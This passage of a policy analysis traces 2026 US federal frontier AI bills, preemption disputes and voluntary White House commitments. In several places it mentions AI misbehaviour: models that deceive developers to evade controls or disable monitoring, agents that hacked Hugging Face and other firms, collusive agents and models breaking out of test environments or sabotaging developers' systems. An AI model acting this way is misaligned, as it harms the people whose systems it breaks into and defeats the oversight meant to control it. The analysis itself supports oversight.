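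Most of this came from the state laws, but the mandatory audits and the fines of up to $1 million per day went further than California's SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could also write rules setting minimum quality standards, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If those rules applied to safety frameworks, federal officials could demand more than the bare-bones document xAI uses to comply in California.

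In a few places the draft was weaker than the laws it would replace. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while California's incident-reporting duty applies regardless of revenue. The draft would not have covered a laboratory that trained a very powerful model but sold nothing.

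The draft also defined a critical safety incident differently from SB 53. Its definition was broader in that it didn't require anyone to be harmed, but FPF noted that it left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Congress would have suspended California's rule, so a developer whose unreleased model switched off part of its monitoring might not have had to tell anyone, unless the event fitted another part of the draft's definition.

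The preemption clause was narrower than the one in the March framework. It would have covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on the use of AI, and it would have expired after three years. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new national standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. There was still a difference, because most of the duties in the federalized laws would have continued as federal requirements. Trahan's office listed California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as simply preempted.

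In March, Mowshowitz had endorsed the idea that Congress should override state law only on subjects it has deliberately decided. By that standard, the draft was much better than the framework but still failed. Congress would have made decisions about safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, but it would also have barred states from regulating anything else about AI development, including problems nobody had noticed yet.

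### Critics who liked the duties and disliked the price

ARI had started advertising in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws before Trahan published the draft bill. After its release, Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and complained that the bill would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for being bipartisan and for covering catastrophic risk and loss of control, which the framework did not address. But he thought it did too little to justify overriding the states, and said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

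Others who cared about frontier risk gave the duties more credit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. But he wrote in July that it was "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says its author had called the draft "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet" and had hoped Congress would speed up.

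These critics agreed that the duties were good but disagreed about how valuable they were. That disagreement had been easy to overlook in March because there were no duties then. Carson said in July that he could accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal approach, so he presumably objected to the draft because it took too much authority from the states for what it offered.

Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating separately with Congress, offering child-safety and digital-replica bills in exchange for preemption. Both proposed deals required a similar concession from the states, but only Obernolte and Trahan offered safety rules for frontier models in return.

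### The July bill

On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced its frontier section as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, calls the bill a "risk-based framework".

The bill's sponsors changed who would be covered. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defined a frontier developer as any company that had trained, or started to train, a model above SB 53's computing threshold. The heavier duties depended on how much a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI over the previous 36 months, rather than on revenue, much as Dean Ball had proposed in 2025.

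The bill also created an Under Secretary for AI Security with power to write rules, although the White House had advised in March against creating a new rulemaking body. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, noted that the bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets officials stop a model because it is too dangerous.

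The preemption clause shrank again. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists these as risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could probably still have regulated other parts of AI development, such as training data. Policy Gradients understood the clause to cover new state laws. On that reading, SB 53 might have stayed in force, but California could not have strengthened its main provisions. Unlike the June clause, this one would have restricted little besides the kind of law that safety advocates had spent two years getting passed.

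ARI's response was milder than in June. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed the mandatory safety frameworks and independent audits but still objected to the preemption. It also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. California's whistleblower protection would probably have survived, since it falls outside the three areas, but it wouldn't help an employee in Texas.

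Trahan's office had statements from nine organizations supporting the bill. One was from Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, who argued in a collection published by Capitol Releases that technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" would do better. A clear weakness is that developers may look for the most lenient verifier, so much would depend on how strictly the government licensed verifiers.

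By October the FRONTIER Act had become a standard for judging other bills. Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, published in Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's bill much weaker than the Obernolte-Trahan bill and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Anthropic, which had helped to fund Carson's Public First Action, was thus asking Congress for less than many of the campaigners wanted.

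### What became of Senator Cruz's bill

Senator Ted Cruz had promised a bill in line with the March framework by the end of April. In September he was instead negotiating a much stronger bill with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized Reuters reporting from two Senate aides and two other people close to the talks. Under the proposal, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

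This was a major change for Cruz, who had led the campaign for a moratorium in 2025, but the draft would still have overridden state AI laws. Its scope was also uncertain. Cruz said he was concerned about catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, and a law limited to those would not have covered the AI agents that broke into other companies' computers that summer. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, but the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests.

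The duty of care might have addressed another objection from March, that the framework gave injured people no new way to hold a developer responsible. That would depend on whether victims could enforce the duty or only the government could, which was unclear because the negotiators had published no text.

Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. In early December, Transformer counted three serious frontier AI bills, none of them Cruz's.

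### FLI and ARI ask for binding rules

On 16 September, FLI, ARI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and many other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. The letter, published by ARI (2026), set out what they called the minimum for a federal law:

- The government, not AI companies, must set binding safety standards.
- Independent audits of advanced models must be mandatory.
- Federal law must be a floor, so that states can add stricter rules.

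On the last point, they wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". Neither the Senate draft, as Reuters described it, nor the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have met that condition.

The groups also argued differently than they had in March, when FLI had talked about families and jobs. Now FLI and the others told senators that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They mentioned chatbot rules for children in a sentence near the end, as something that also deserved attention. They still had allies with quite different concerns, including the signatories Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies.

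### The White House prefers promises

By then the administration had started to ask more of developers, but not by law. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the administration invited AI companies to review a new safety framework in early August. The White House did not publish the document, so companies could comment on rules for their own models that outside critics could not read.

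At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, stop the models from hacking, hire outside auditors, and have an independent committee of each company's board review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The White House did not announce a way to enforce the agreement, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation.

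These promises cover more of frontier risk than the March framework did, but a company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. The groups had raised the same concern about earlier voluntary commitments two weeks before, writing in their letter that these would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline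 for finishing their work.

### What changed lawmakers' minds?

Policy changed a lot between March and December, and the advocates would like some of the credit. The order of events helps distinguish the possible causes.

Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April, before the June order and the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate since then, above all among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI. He reports that Trahan credited Mythos with changing her thinking. This is good evidence that Mythos influenced the later proposals, because it includes a lawmaker's own account of why she acted. It also suggests that the criticism in March hadn't persuaded the administration, since its officials had heard much the same arguments before.

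The summer's security incidents explain more of what followed. In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, House sponsors responded to the hack by unveiling a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who later wrote the MONITOR Act, cited developers who "lose control of rogue collusive AI agents" when arguing for legislation (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). In November Representative Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, made a similar argument for the SAFE AI Act, saying that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". The June draft came out before the incidents,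 so they can't explain the duties in it.

Lawmakers have credited outside advice in a few cases. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, acknowledged input from researchers, experts and civil society advocates, according to Obernolte's office. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how far AI systems are automating AI research. Representative Whitesides's office presented the bill as a direct response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives. This is the clearest documented case of a warning about AI risk leading to a bill, but the warning came from inside the industry rather than from the groups that attacked the framework.

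The advocates probably had the most influence on preemption. They campaigned against the June draft's preemption clause, and the sponsors narrowed it within seven weeks. Policy Gradients explains that the new bill had to answer substantial criticism of the draft over preemption. But unions, the ACLU and the House Democrats' AI commission had also objected to the draft, and Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". Trahan would have had reason to retreat even without ARI's advertisements.

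The final change came on 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, when Trahan announced that a revised FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws survive. Jacobs and her colleagues published an outline of the SAFE AI Act with the same feature that day. The timing suggests that the elections mattered, because Democrats had won the House and a Democratic sponsor no longer needed to offer preemption to get a bill onto the House floor in 2027. None of the sponsors gave this as a reason, though, and the advocates may also have influenced the change, since they had asked the Senate two months earlier for federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

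### Three bills in December

Transformer complained in March that the framework had no policy on frontier risk. Its later article *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which the article called "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

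The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations to examine models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would also have those organizations test models, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Under a statute, companies would at least know in advance what they had to show, unlike under the export controls the administration used against Fable 5 in June.

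The draft SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs, Don Beyer of Virginia and Celeste Maloy of Utah, is the strongest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters for loss of control because a model can escape or sabotage its developer's computers without being released. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.

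In March, the White House wanted to protect developers from liability. The SAFE AI Act would instead make them liable when their models take unintended actions that harm someone else. If a company's AI agents broke into a hospital's network during a test, the hospital might not have to prove that the company was careless, depending on how Congress wrote the rule. The draft doesn't treat a criminal's use of a model for fraud the same way, but state negligence law could still apply because the bill leaves stronger state protections in place.

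Under the draft, CAISI could also make companies accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight, which few of the March critics had asked for. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. FLI had demanded limits of this kind in September.

Only the SAFE AI Act clearly meets all three conditions in the September letter. The revised FRONTIER Act fails the condition that mattered most to the groups, because under it the government would not set binding standards. All three bills would meet Mowshowitz's condition from March, because they would leave stronger state rules on frontier risk in place.

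But his point about leverage now works against the advocates, because AI companies have little reason to support a bill that adds federal duties and keeps the state ones. Broadband Breakfast raised this problem when it asked whether the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, could accept a federal floor. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure is therefore mostly a guess about growth, but it indicates how much the industry thinks is at stake.

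The bills have also lost Republican support as they have become stronger. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not formally joined the revised version by 4 December, though Trahan said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy of Utah, where the White House helped stop a frontier safety bill in February. She said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, that the act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Any of the three bills would need more Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

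Congress also has little time, because bills it has not passed by early January lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. If the new Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act immediately, the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. For now, federal safety policy for frontier models consists mostly of voluntary reviews and companies' promises. The next binding rules will come from New York, whose RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.
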